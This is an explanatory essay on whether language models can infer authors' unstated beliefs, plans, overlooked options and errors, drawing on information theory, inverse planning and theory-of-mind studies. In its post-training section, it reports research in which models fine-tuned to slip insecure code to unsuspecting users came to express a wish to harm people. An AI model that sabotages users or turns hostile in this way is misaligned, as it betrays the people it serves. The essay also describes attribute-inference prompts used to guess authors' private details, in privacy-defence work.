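# Can AI infer what human authors leave unsaid, fail to consider or get wrong?

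## What a text leaves out, and why a model might infer it

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, nearly all of it finished, such as articles, manuals, emails and reports. Finished writing omits most of the thinking behind it. Authors leave out what they take for granted, and they usually stop before explaining what they will do next. They also miss options and make errors without noticing. How much of this a model can infer from the words alone matters to anyone who gives it a half-explained task or asks it to check an argument.

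Take a memo from the manager of a small clinic. The clinic, the manager and the figures are invented.

> Patients missed 1,000 appointments last year. At £40 each, that cost us £40,000. I propose that we send every patient a text-message reminder two days before the visit.

The manager assumes that patients forget their appointments. She never writes this down, but the proposal makes little sense without it, since a reminder won't bring in a patient who has decided not to come. If her colleagues agree, she plans to start with a pilot among one doctor's patients. She has not thought of evening appointments, which might suit people who cannot leave work. Her £40,000 figure is too high because reception staff gave some of the empty slots to walk-in patients, so those slots cost the clinic nothing.

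Her belief that patients forget is *unstated content*, something the author believed or intended but did not write. The pilot is an *intended next step*, something the author planned to do or write after the text ends. Evening appointments are an *unconsidered alternative*, an option or explanation relevant to the text that the author never thought of. Counting refilled slots as losses is a *mistaken thought*, an error in the author's beliefs or reasoning, whether or not it shows in the text. The four differ most in how someone could check a guess about them, because the ground truth, the independent record used to judge whether an inference is right, is in a different place for each.

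| Kind of omission | In the clinic memo | Where the ground truth lies | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated content | Patients forget to come | The author's mind | Have her record her reasons before she writes |
| Intended next step | A pilot | The author's later acts | See what she does |
| Unconsidered alternative | Evening appointments | The author's judgement once told | Put the idea to her and ask whether it is new and relevant |
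| Mistaken thought | Refilled slots count as losses | The world | Check the appointment book |

These records are imperfect evidence of what the manager was thinking. If she planned a pilot but dropped it when the director cut her budget, her later actions would misrepresent what she had intended. The appointment book can prove that £40,000 is too high, but not that she believed the figure. She may have known about the walk-ins and wanted a bigger number. The omission of evening appointments is the hardest to check, since the text would be the same whether she never thought of them or rejected them a year ago because the building closes at six.

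### Predicting the next word

Developers build a language model in stages, beginning with pretraining. They cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They give the model the start of a document, have it assign a probability to every possible next token, and then adjust its internal numbers so that the actual next token would get a higher probability. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces the idea of predicting what comes next in a text to the mathematician Andrey Markov, who modelled language as a chain of symbols, and to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 proposed predicting each character from a table of the few characters before it.

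Training minimises a penalty, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 1 bit for a token given a probability of one half and 2 bits for one given a quarter.

This procedure makes no reference to authors. But Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well can require some grasp of whatever produced it. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, for example, a model needs to know how to multiply long numbers. The researchers also give a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what Linda knows, what David wants and what kind of writer is telling it.

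Probability theory puts this in one line:

p(next | text) = Σ p(next | text, author) × p(author | text), with the sum running over all possible authors.

Here "author" means any set of traits that affects what a person writes. p(author | text) is a guess about who is writing, given the text so far, and p(next | text, author) is how likely that author is to write a given continuation. A model's *author model* is what it infers about the writer, such as their knowledge, aims and habits.

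Suppose that memos about missed appointments come from two types of manager in equal numbers, those who think patients forget and those who think patients choose to stay away. Managers who think patients forget use the phrase "text-message reminder" with probability 0.6. For managers who think patients choose, the probability is 0.2. Once the phrase appears, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

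p(thinks patients forget | phrase) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

Suppose the next sentence mentions busy or absent-minded patients with probability 0.5 if the author thinks patients forget, and 0.1 if not. The mixture gives such a sentence a probability of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4, while a predictor that learned nothing about the author from the phrase would stay at 0.3. If the sentence appears, the mixture's loss is about 0.42 bits lower than the other predictor's. If it doesn't, the mixture's loss is about 0.22 bits higher. On average, it is roughly 0.03 bits lower. That is a tiny improvement, but pretraining runs over trillions of tokens, and distinguishing people who forget from people who refuse also helps predict text about unpaid bills and overdue library books.

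But the formula is an identity that holds for any set of authors and any predictor with the right probabilities, so it cannot show how a network arrives at those probabilities. A network might reach 0.4 by representing the manager's belief and working forward from it, or by learning that "reminder" tends to come before "busy". Statisticians face the same choice when they model documents. A word such as "bar" may become more likely because of another word much earlier in the document, or because a hidden context shifts the odds throughout the document. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes both options and adopts the hidden context.

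Experimenters can design training data so that a model can't rely on memorised associations. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), every training sequence comes from a small, newly generated program, which the paper calls a language, and no language is used twice. Associations between particular symbols don't carry over from one language to the next, so a model can predict well only by working out the current language from the tokens so far. The ideal predictor weights each possible language by how well it explains those tokens, then averages the languages' predictions, as in the author formula. In ordinary text, the same phrases recur in millions of documents, so a model can predict a lot from word associations before it needs to infer anything about who is writing.

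### Thoughts that leave no trace

Prediction rewards a model for inferring an omitted thought only if the thought changes some text that the model sees. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) supplies the technical idea behind this limit, *predictive sufficiency*. A summary s of the text so far is predictive sufficient if

p(next | text) = p(next | s),

which means that anyone who has the summary gains nothing further from the full text when predicting the next token. A perfect predictor's internal state should amount to such a summary, and it need not contain anything else. Imagine two managers who write the clinic memo word for word, one to save money and the other to impress her director, and whose later writing is also identical. No training signal separates them. A model that ignores the difference pays no penalty, and information theory can say how much uncertainty about the motive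 has to remain.

Evidence of what the manager left out may also be in texts other than her memo. The belief that patients forget their appointments affects the wording of many documents about missed appointments, and some writers state it outright. The pilot may appear in a follow-up report. A model can detect that the £40,000 is inflated if its training text includes accounts of clinics that refill empty slots. Evening appointments are different, because an idea that never occurred to the manager cannot have influenced her wording. A model may well have learned from accounts of other clinics that evening appointments are an option, so it can suggest them to her, but it can't tell from this whether she had already thought of them.

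Writers never write down much of the relevant thinking. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed outcome of a much wordier thought process.

### Reading goals from actions

People solve a similar problem whenever they watch someone else act. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour accordingly; false-belief tasks, which ask whether a child can anticipate what a mistaken person will do, are its classic test. A mathematical account of one part of this ability is *inverse planning*. Planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what someone did and asks which goals would have led them to do it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write the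 basic formula as

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal),

where every term also depends on the surroundings. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one multiplies the two terms for each candidate goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. P(actions | goal) comes from an assumption that people take roughly efficient routes to what they want. The assumption is loose on purpose. Better actions are more probable than worse ones, and a single parameter sets how reliably the agent picks the best.

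To test the account, Baker and colleagues showed sixteen volunteers short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes a solid wall blocked the direct route. While the dot was going round it, A and B seemed about equally likely, because the shortest path to either was nearly the same. In other mazes the wall had a gap. If the dot went round the wall anyway, the volunteers soon rated B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The inverse-planning model reproduced these judgements closely, and the version that fitted best allowed the dot to change its goal along the way.

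What a writer could have said but didn't is evidence of what she thinks, just as what she wrote is. Suppose a clinic manager writes a memo proposing reminders to reduce missed visits. If she thought patients were choosing to stay away, she might have proposed a charge for missed visits instead, so it is more likely that she thinks they forget. This inference works only if a charge was an option. If the law forbids the clinic to charge, the absence of that proposal is not evidence of what she thinks.

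To predict what an agent will do next, Baker and colleagues average over the possible goals:

P(next actions | actions) = Σ P(next actions | goal) × P(goal | actions).

This is the author formula with goals in place of authors. It is harder to apply to writing, because the volunteers chose among three goals drawn on the screen, whereas the reader of a memo has no list of the manager's possible aims. The basic formula also works less well when people make mistakes. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), people watched a player in a puzzle game waste a key and so lose access to the gem it wanted. They still recognised which gem the player was after, but a standard model that assumes nearly optimal planning shifted probability towards a gem that needed no key.

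### Language models as models of authors

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) is an early statement of the view that language models infer what an author believes and wants. Andreas claimed that models of the time, while predicting text, sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it. He also claimed that these representations influence what the model writes, much as a person's intentions influence what the person says. Both claims rest on a simple account of how people produce text. Their beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention to communicate something, and that intention leads to words, which are all the model receives.

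Andreas illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and consists of randomly selected propositions that the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labels showing who wrote each one. A linear classifier could then identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of what it generated was A-type, although he had not trained it to be controlled this way.

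So the network had learned about authors solely because doing so improved its predictions. Once it has identified an author's type, it can also predict beliefs that the author has not yet written down, which is a simple case of inferring unstated content. The setup makes this inference easier, however, because an author's whole mind is a list of propositions, any of which may appear in the text. There are also only three types of author, each with more than 3,000 articles, while clinic managers are more varied.

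Andreas cited earlier experiments as evidence from real text. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, and forcing that unit up or down changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Lin and colleagues found that the author implied by a prompt also affected how a language model answered questions that invite popular misconceptions. The model answered about 38% of them truthfully under an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither experiment shows much about what authors omit, since reviewers generally make their opinion plain and the prompt described Professor Smith outright. Andreas wrote that the findings covered only narrow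 slices of belief and intention, and the models are now several generations old.

Later work extends the idea to post-training, in which developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on judgements of its replies. Marks and colleagues propose that the model treats each training example as evidence about what sort of character would reply like that. Their best evidence comes from models trained to give insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests. These models can go on to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. This broad change does not occur when the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, although the code itself is essentially the same. Insecure code implies that its author is sabotaging the user if the user did not ask for it, and complying if the user did. The comparison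 is close to a controlled test of author inference, though Marks and colleagues remain unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the idea explains.

Post-training also makes author models harder to observe. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models tuned on human feedback predict ordinary text consistently worse than the pretrained models they came from, even after further training at prediction, so the incentive to infer authors comes mainly from pretraining. A model's direct answers may also be a poor guide to what it represents. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), models asked whether a human or an AI wrote a text are weak judges, and some err toward "human" while others err toward "AI". The paper's thesis is that post-training changes how models turn what they represent into answers. A chatbot's wrong answer about an author is therefore weak evidence that the network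 has no author model.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six leading models that misjudged an author's age, reports as well established that models can infer demographic attributes from text. It cites an audit by Wyss and Overdorf in which a classifier had to match social-media posts to their authors. The audit found no measurable demographic bias when the true author was among the candidates, but when the true author was removed, the classifier tended to choose someone demographically similar. A model can evidently recognise the kind of person who is writing without identifying the individual.

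Few of these studies have a record of what an author was thinking. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, obtained one by having 55 participants write down a question and then a short text answering it. The participants wrote by hand in a classroom so that they could not use a language model. Each then invented two other questions that might plausibly have prompted the text. The resulting 335 texts could not have been in any model's training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.76 at picking the real question out of the three. Human raters scored 0.60, and a simple word-counting classifier scored 0.35, barely better than chance.

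The real questions were somewhat closer in meaning to the texts than the invented ones, which could have helped the models identify them, but Creanga and Dinu found no link between that closeness and the models' choices. A more serious reservation is that an 80-word reply to "Why do people get upset?" comes close to stating its question, whereas inferring the clinic manager's belief about forgetful patients takes a further step. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to the quality of their guesses. When Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking had to produce the question without any options, its stated confidence was always above 80% and correlated only weakly (0.25) with how close the guess came to the question the author had written down.

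## How much unstated content can be recovered from text alone

A manager might write the same clinic memo because she wants to save money or because she wants to impress her director. If the two motives are equally likely, a reader who has only the memo can name the right one at most half the time, however much they have read about clinics. A colleague who knows that the manager has just applied for a promotion can do better.

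In information theory, *conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about one thing once another is known. The memo leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the motive, the same as a fair coin toss. If the colleague's knowledge makes her 90% sure, whichever motive it points to, about 0.47 bits remain, so her knowledge adds about 0.53 bits to what the memo provides.

### A ceiling on correct guesses

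Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, turn this kind of accounting into a general limit. They write M for the meaning a speaker intends, U for the utterance, and C for the context, which covers everything apart from the utterance, including who is speaking and what they said earlier. One of their examples comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A builder shouts "Slab!" and his workmates understand that he wants them to bring him one. The word is U, the request is M, and the building site is part of C. The three are related by

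H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

H(M | U) is the uncertainty about the meaning for someone who has only the words, and H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the context. The mutual information, I(M; C | U), is how much knowing the context reduces the uncertainty. The first quantity is the sum of the other two, which for the clinic memo is 1 = 0.47 + 0.53. Cheng and Cotterell assume that H(M | U, C) is usually small, because people mostly understand each other, so context resolves most of the uncertainty the words leave.

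Their M is something the speaker wants the listener to grasp, whereas the manager may not want anyone to guess why she wrote the memo. But the algebra applies to any fact about a writer's mind, including motives, assumptions and plans. It also applies when two states of mind lead to the same behaviour, as when an observer tries to tell a person's errors from her preferences.

To get from uncertainty to accuracy, Cheng and Cotterell use Fano's inequality, a standard result. If there are K possible meanings and a guess is wrong with probability e, then

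H(M | U) ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the guess is wrong. Imagine someone who has made a guess and wants to remove all remaining doubt. They need to find out whether the guess was wrong, which is worth at most h(e) bits. If it was, they also need to find out which of the other K − 1 meanings is right, worth at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Together these must cover all the uncertainty that the text left, so a text that leaves a lot of uncertainty forces a high error rate. A language model computes its internal state from the text and can't extract more about the meaning than the text contains. The limit therefore holds for any model, even one with unlimited training data.

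If a text has four possible meanings and 1 bit of uncertainty remains after reading it, the smallest error rate that satisfies the inequality is about 0.19, so a reader can guess correctly at most about 81% of the time. A reader can reach that ceiling if one meaning has a probability of 0.81 and the other three share the rest equally. But 1 bit also remains when the text rules out two of the meanings and leaves the other two equally likely, and then the best guess is right only half the time. The true limit may therefore be much lower than the bound.

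### How close models come

No experiment could refute a correct theorem, so the tests mainly show how close real systems get to the ceiling. Cheng and Cotterell began with six artificial languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols have one fixed meaning each. The other five are context-dependent: without the context, all ten meanings are equally likely, and with it only one is possible. The languages differed in how often speakers used the context-dependent symbols. The researchers trained small neural networks to guess the meaning from the symbol alone, and the best network stayed below the ceiling in every language. The ceiling can be loose, however. In the language where speakers use a fixed-meaning symbol 60% of the time, the best possible accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, but Fano's inequality gives a ceiling of about 0.8.

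The next test used Mandarin, in which speakers can drop a pronoun when the context makes it clear, so "Have chewing gum?" can mean "Do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell used 904,996 lines of television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, either spoken (79.7%) or dropped (20.3%). Each line is labeled with which of twelve pronouns the speaker meant. The researchers fed lines to six language models, three of them also trained on images, and trained a small network to predict the pronoun from each model's internal state.

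A simple rule that uses the pronoun if there is one, and otherwise picks "I", scored 0.85. Since the rule gets every spoken pronoun right, that score means it gets only about a quarter of the dropped ones right. The models scored barely higher, and the paper gives the ceiling as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another. Training on images didn't help, which is unsurprising because the test doesn't show the models the pictures.

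The ceiling may be too low. Cheng and Cotterell count thirteen possible forms of utterance, the twelve pronouns and the gap, but the models read the whole line, and its other words also carry information. A question about chewing gum, for example, is more likely to concern "you" than "I". If the calculation used only the thirteen forms, it overstated the uncertainty for a reader of the full line.

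The test of continuous meanings used a game in which two people see the same three colour chips. The speaker describes a target chip, for example as "darkish red", and the listener tries to pick it out. The test used 38,975 rounds in which the listener picked the right chip. The models had to estimate the colour from the description alone, and an estimate counted as correct if it fell within 0.2 of the target on axes scaled from 0 to 1. Every model scored below the calculated ceiling of 0.70.

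Fano's inequality applies only to a finite list of meanings, so Cheng and Cotterell replaced the range of colours with spaced reference points and bounded how often a decoder could identify the nearest one. Their proof assumes that a good estimate always has the same nearest reference point as the true colour, which fails near a boundary between two points. Suppose meanings are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 4, with reference points at 0, 2 and 4, and the words reveal only whether the meaning is above or below 2. A listener who answers 1 or 3 is always within 1 of the truth. But the words leave a full bit of uncertainty about the nearest reference point, so the formula caps the listener's success rate at about 0.77 when it is actually 1. The 0.70 for colours is therefore better treated as an estimate than as a proven limit. The theorem for a finite list of meanings doesn't have this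 problem.

None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and Cheng and Cotterell think the strongest models might come closer to the ceiling. A more important limitation is that the tests used single utterances with no surrounding text. The previous subtitle would often show who was being asked about the gum, but the tests leave it out because the framework counts earlier conversation as context. A model reading a long report has all the preceding text. Each added sentence moves information from the context, C, to the utterance, U, which on average can only reduce H(M | U). The ceiling for a given memo therefore depends on how much of the situation someone wrote down.

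### Learning what words mean from words alone

A model could also fall short of the ceiling because it never learned how words relate to what people mean by them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised this worry in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable two people use to talk. The octopus learns to predict their replies well, although it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and poses as one of them. When the other person is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus doesn't know what would help.

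Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey. Only the expressions pass through the cable, so in their view the octopus can't learn meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects the argument to a distinction associated with the philosopher Paul Grice, between the standard meaning of an expression and what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. Most unstated content is the second kind of meaning. The standard meaning of the clinic memo is that patients will get text messages, but the manager also has in mind that patients forget.

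Part of this dispute is about definitions. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) observes that a system that handles only forms fails by definition if understanding requires a link to intentions. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in their part of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, knew of no definitive reason why future models could not come to understand language, and concluded that scepticism about them "may be premature". The choice of definition does not affect whether a guess about what the manager believes is correct.

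Cheng and Cotterell's result allows intended meaning to be recovered from words to varying degrees, while the octopus argument rules it out entirely. If people who use certain words nearly always intend the same thing by them, the words are enough to identify the intention. But the researchers trained their decoders on examples labelled with the correct meaning, an advantage the octopus lacked. The ceiling on recovery applies even to a learner with labels, so it doesn't show whether a learner without them could come close to it.

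Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied the unlabelled case mathematically, using programming languages. Programmers often write assertions, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", to check that two expressions have the same value. They usually expect these assertions to pass, so the text of a program contains clues to its meaning. Merrill and colleagues asked whether a learner could work out how to interpret a language if it could find out whether any two expressions are equal in any context.

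A learner can recover meaning from text alone if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the expression, then uses that string's position as the expression's meaning. Expressions with the same value therefore get the same number.

The method can fail when an expression's value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number m, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages test whether a number n is less than m. If the learner has tried every n up to 1,000 and the answer was always "true", m could be infinite or 1,001. Testing larger numbers leaves the same uncertainty, so no learner can handle every language in the family correctly after finitely many questions. The result would still hold if the answers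 revealed speakers' intentions instead of standard meanings.

But this standard is much stricter than the one anyone applies to the reader of a memo, because it permits no errors across infinitely many contexts. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has a maximum, the learner can find m quickly by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for numbers up to a million. They suspect that a result like their theorem holds for natural languages, but they did not prove it. The theorem rules out perfect interpretation in some artificial cases and does not show how good an imperfect reader can become.

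### What nearly everyone leaves out

More text helps only if some of it contains what the first author omitted, and people tend to omit the same things. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term *reporting bias* for the gap between how common things are in the world and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears roughly 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. "Was late" appears about fifteen times as often as "was on time". Per mile travelled, motorcycles crash far more often than aeroplanes, but plane crashes appear in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

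Gordon and Van Durme also examined Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text. It had extracted the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. A program that used these counts to estimate how common each organ is would infer that spleens are rare. Another system, Cyc, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its knowledge base included only famous people from that time.

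Part of the explanation comes from Grice, who proposed that speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. People don't say "the man with two legs" because listeners assume two legs. People also write about what interests them, which is why texts mention murders more often than breathing. The clinic manager's silence about forgetful patients fits Grice's account if her colleagues already believe that patients forget.

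People's wording can indirectly reveal what they leave out. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" reveals an expectation that dropped glasses break, and "the tree had no branches" suggests that trees usually have them. Similarly, a clinic's report that "we sent reminders, but patients still didn't come" shows that its author expected reminders to bring patients in. A model that learns how people choose what to mention can use such sentences to infer unstated content that a simple count of mentions would miss.

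Some developers have hoped that with enough data these rare traces would add up. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested this on models that handle images and text. Someone who posts a photo of a crowd at a match is more likely to mention the match than to count the people. The researchers searched captions for words about position, number, time and negation, then checked samples by hand to see whether the captions used them to describe the image. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of captioned web images, describe where one thing is relative to another. The estimates were 0.1% for negation, 0.2% for time and 1.7% for counting. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of captions.

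The researchers then gave models tasks that depend on these kinds of description. In one, a model saw two household objects and chose whether the first was on, under, left of or right of the second. Across the tasks, open-source models scored 54 percentage points below people on average. Larger models and larger training sets did not close the gap. Captions translated from other languages did not close it either, presumably because speakers of those languages omit the same things.

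Asking people for the missing information helped. Annotators given more detailed instructions mentioned position and number two to three times as often when describing the same photographs, and further training on descriptions collected this way improved the models. The experiment is only a partial guide to systems that learn from text, because a caption accompanies a picture that already shows most of what the caption omits, whereas the writer of an instruction manual has to state which part goes on the left. Kamath and colleagues also regard the text-only problem as largely solved by collections of common-sense statements, which people compiled because ordinary writing omits them.

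### What other documents supply

People usually respond to the problem of omission by arguing that other authors state what one author leaves out. This works well for facts about the world. A person who reads one anatomy textbook learns that everyone has a spleen, even if other books rarely mention it. Gordon and Van Durme describe a later version of Knext's method that makes a similar correction by letting a general rule about body parts override the low count for spleens.

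Sometimes no document states the missing fact, but many documents contain a little evidence for it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can combine such evidence during training. In one of its five tasks, the researchers further trained a model on statements of the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. No single statement identified the city, but the model could afterwards say that it was Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning.

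Models sometimes managed this even when they failed with the training examples placed in the prompt. GPT-4 did better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and both are now several generations old. The tasks were tidier than ordinary text. The researchers built the data around one hidden fact or rule at a time, whereas documents about missed appointments disagree with each other and some of their authors are wrong. The researchers themselves called for more realistic tests.

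According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models can describe a behaviour they have been trained to show, even though nobody described it to them. The paper itself studies abduction, which means finding a hypothesis that would explain an observation, here using facts from earlier training data. It suggests that abduction could explain why models absorb more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. In the experiments that found this difference, later training data confirmed one source's claims and contradicted another's. A model that absorbs more from the first source may have inferred something about the sources as well as the facts. Such an inference would help in deciding which accounts of missed appointments to believe.

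Other documents can help a reader of the clinic memo in two different ways. Thousands of reports from other clinics can teach a model how often managers who propose reminders believe that patients forget. This brings the model's guesses closer to the ceiling, but the ceiling stays where it was, because Fano's inequality already allows for a reader who knows these rates perfectly. A document D about this particular manager can change the ceiling itself:

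H(M | U, D) = H(M | U) − I(M; D | U).

If D is a letter in which she applies for a promotion, the reader gets the same clue her colleague had, and the average uncertainty about her motive falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

### Inferring who wrote a text

Some facts about an author leave traces in almost everything they write. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab and colleagues, 2023) found that language models could infer many personal attributes from collections of someone's posts. According to a survey, *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the researchers used 520 Reddit profiles labelled by hand with the author's age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, birthplace and income. GPT-4's first guess was correct 84.6% of the time across all the attributes.

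Many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that 1 in 100 people on a forum are nurses, and that nurses are twice as likely as other members to complain about night shifts. One such complaint raises the probability that the writer is a nurse from 1% to about 2%. Ten different remarks, each twice as likely to come from a nurse, multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if they are independent, and raise the probability to about 91%. In practice the probability rises less because clues overlap. Someone who complains about night shifts is also more likely to mention being tired, for example.

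The 84.6% partly reflects how the researchers obtained the answers. Hand-labelled profiles show what a person could work out about an author. This may differ from what the author would say, and it probably leaves out attributes that gave no visible sign. According to the survey, people can draw these inferences too, so the danger to privacy comes largely from how much faster a model does it.

Researchers still use the experiment. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), which studies how to protect authors from such guesses, adapts the original prompt. The model is instructed to act as an expert investigator, reason step by step about the comments and their language, and give its three best guesses. Adversarial anonymisation, a defence that relies on a model's guesses to find and rewrite the revealing parts of a text, uses the same prompt.

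Occupation is easier to infer from text than a particular belief, because a nurse's job affects her vocabulary, her examples and when she is free. A manager's belief that patients miss appointments because they forget may affect only one paragraph of one memo. Knowing that the writer is a manager can still help a model guess this belief, if managers and nurses tend to explain missed appointments differently. How much it helps depends on how much people in the same job agree.

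## What theory-of-mind tests show about models

Most theory-of-mind tests are about characters rather than authors. The test-taker reads about a character who has missed something and has to say what the character believes. Researchers have given language models many of these tests to find out whether a model can work out what anyone believes.

### A false-belief task, step by step

In a story from *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), David and Marta buy wine for a party. David stores it in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home and wants to put the wine out. The model has to complete the last sentence, which begins "David thinks the wine is in the".

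In a false-belief story, Marta moves the wine from the garage to the fridge without David seeing, so he still believes it is in the garage. A model asked where David thinks the wine is passes if it answers "garage". In a matching true-belief story, David is there when Marta moves the wine, and the right answer is "fridge". Researchers need both versions because a model that always named the first location would get every false-belief story right.

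The model doesn't have to write anything. Researchers can look up the probability it gives each word and calculate

log odds = log p(garage) − log p(fridge).

Positive log odds count as "garage" and negative log odds as "fridge". Suppose a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.3 and "fridge" 0.1 in the false-belief story. The log odds, using natural logarithms, are about 1.1, so the model passes. If the probabilities in the true-belief story are 0.3 and 0.2, the log odds fall to about 0.4. That still counts as "garage", so the model fails. David's presence changed the model's probabilities, but not by enough to change its answer.

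### Kosinski's passes and Ullman's transparent bag

The psychologist Michal Kosinski, who released his first results in 2023, compared 11 language models with children on two kinds of false-belief task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds did. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that he concluded that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models or the classic tasks don't measure it in people.

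Some tasks use a mislabeled container instead of a moved object. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. Several models got this right. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories, including one in which the bag was transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, but models that had passed the original task still predicted that she would believe the label. They may have learned that characters in such stories believe misleading labels, and applied that pattern without working out what Sam could see.

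Ullman assumed that people would cope easily with changes like this. When other researchers later tested people on altered stories, people also did worse than on the originals, although the models did worse still. It is also unclear whether failing the transparent-bag story shows a misunderstanding of beliefs. A model might understand that people believe what they see, but not realise that transparent plastic lets them see the popcorn.

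### How far language statistics go

Much of this early evidence came from a few commercial models whose training data nobody outside the companies could inspect. Trott and colleagues tested 41 models from five families, all of which anyone can download. They used 12 scenarios like the one about the wine, each in 16 versions, for 192 passages in total. The versions varied whether the character saw the move, which place the story mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence said what the character "thinks" or where he "looks". Every passage mentioned each place twice, so a model could not succeed by counting mentions.

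In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds shifted reliably in the right direction when the character saw the move. But average accuracy was only 56.4%, when guessing would give 50%, and the best models reached 74.5%. The 613 people who each read one passage were right about 82.7% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether the models' probabilities could account for the human answers. If people relied only on the statistical patterns that a model learns from text, then knowing whether David saw the wine move would not improve a prediction of their answers that already used the model's log odds. It improved the prediction for all 41 models. So the patterns these models had learned explain part of human performance but not all of it, even though the models were trained on far more text than any person reads.

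Better models might close the gap. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of about eight percentage points in accuracy. But the best model had 13 billion parameters and beat a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, and none of the seven larger models that the researchers tested separately scored above 73.4%. The researchers left out the leading commercial models because their makers disclose too little about their training, so the study provides little evidence of what the strongest systems can do.

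### Stating a belief and using it

Anyone who knows that David thinks the wine is in the garage should also expect him to look for it there. *SimpleToM*, a 2024 paper by Yuling Gu and colleagues, tests whether models make that step from a character's state of mind to the character's behaviour, and reports a gap between how well they infer the two. Hu and colleagues describe a similar result from 2023, in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track what characters believed but struggled to turn those beliefs into the right action.

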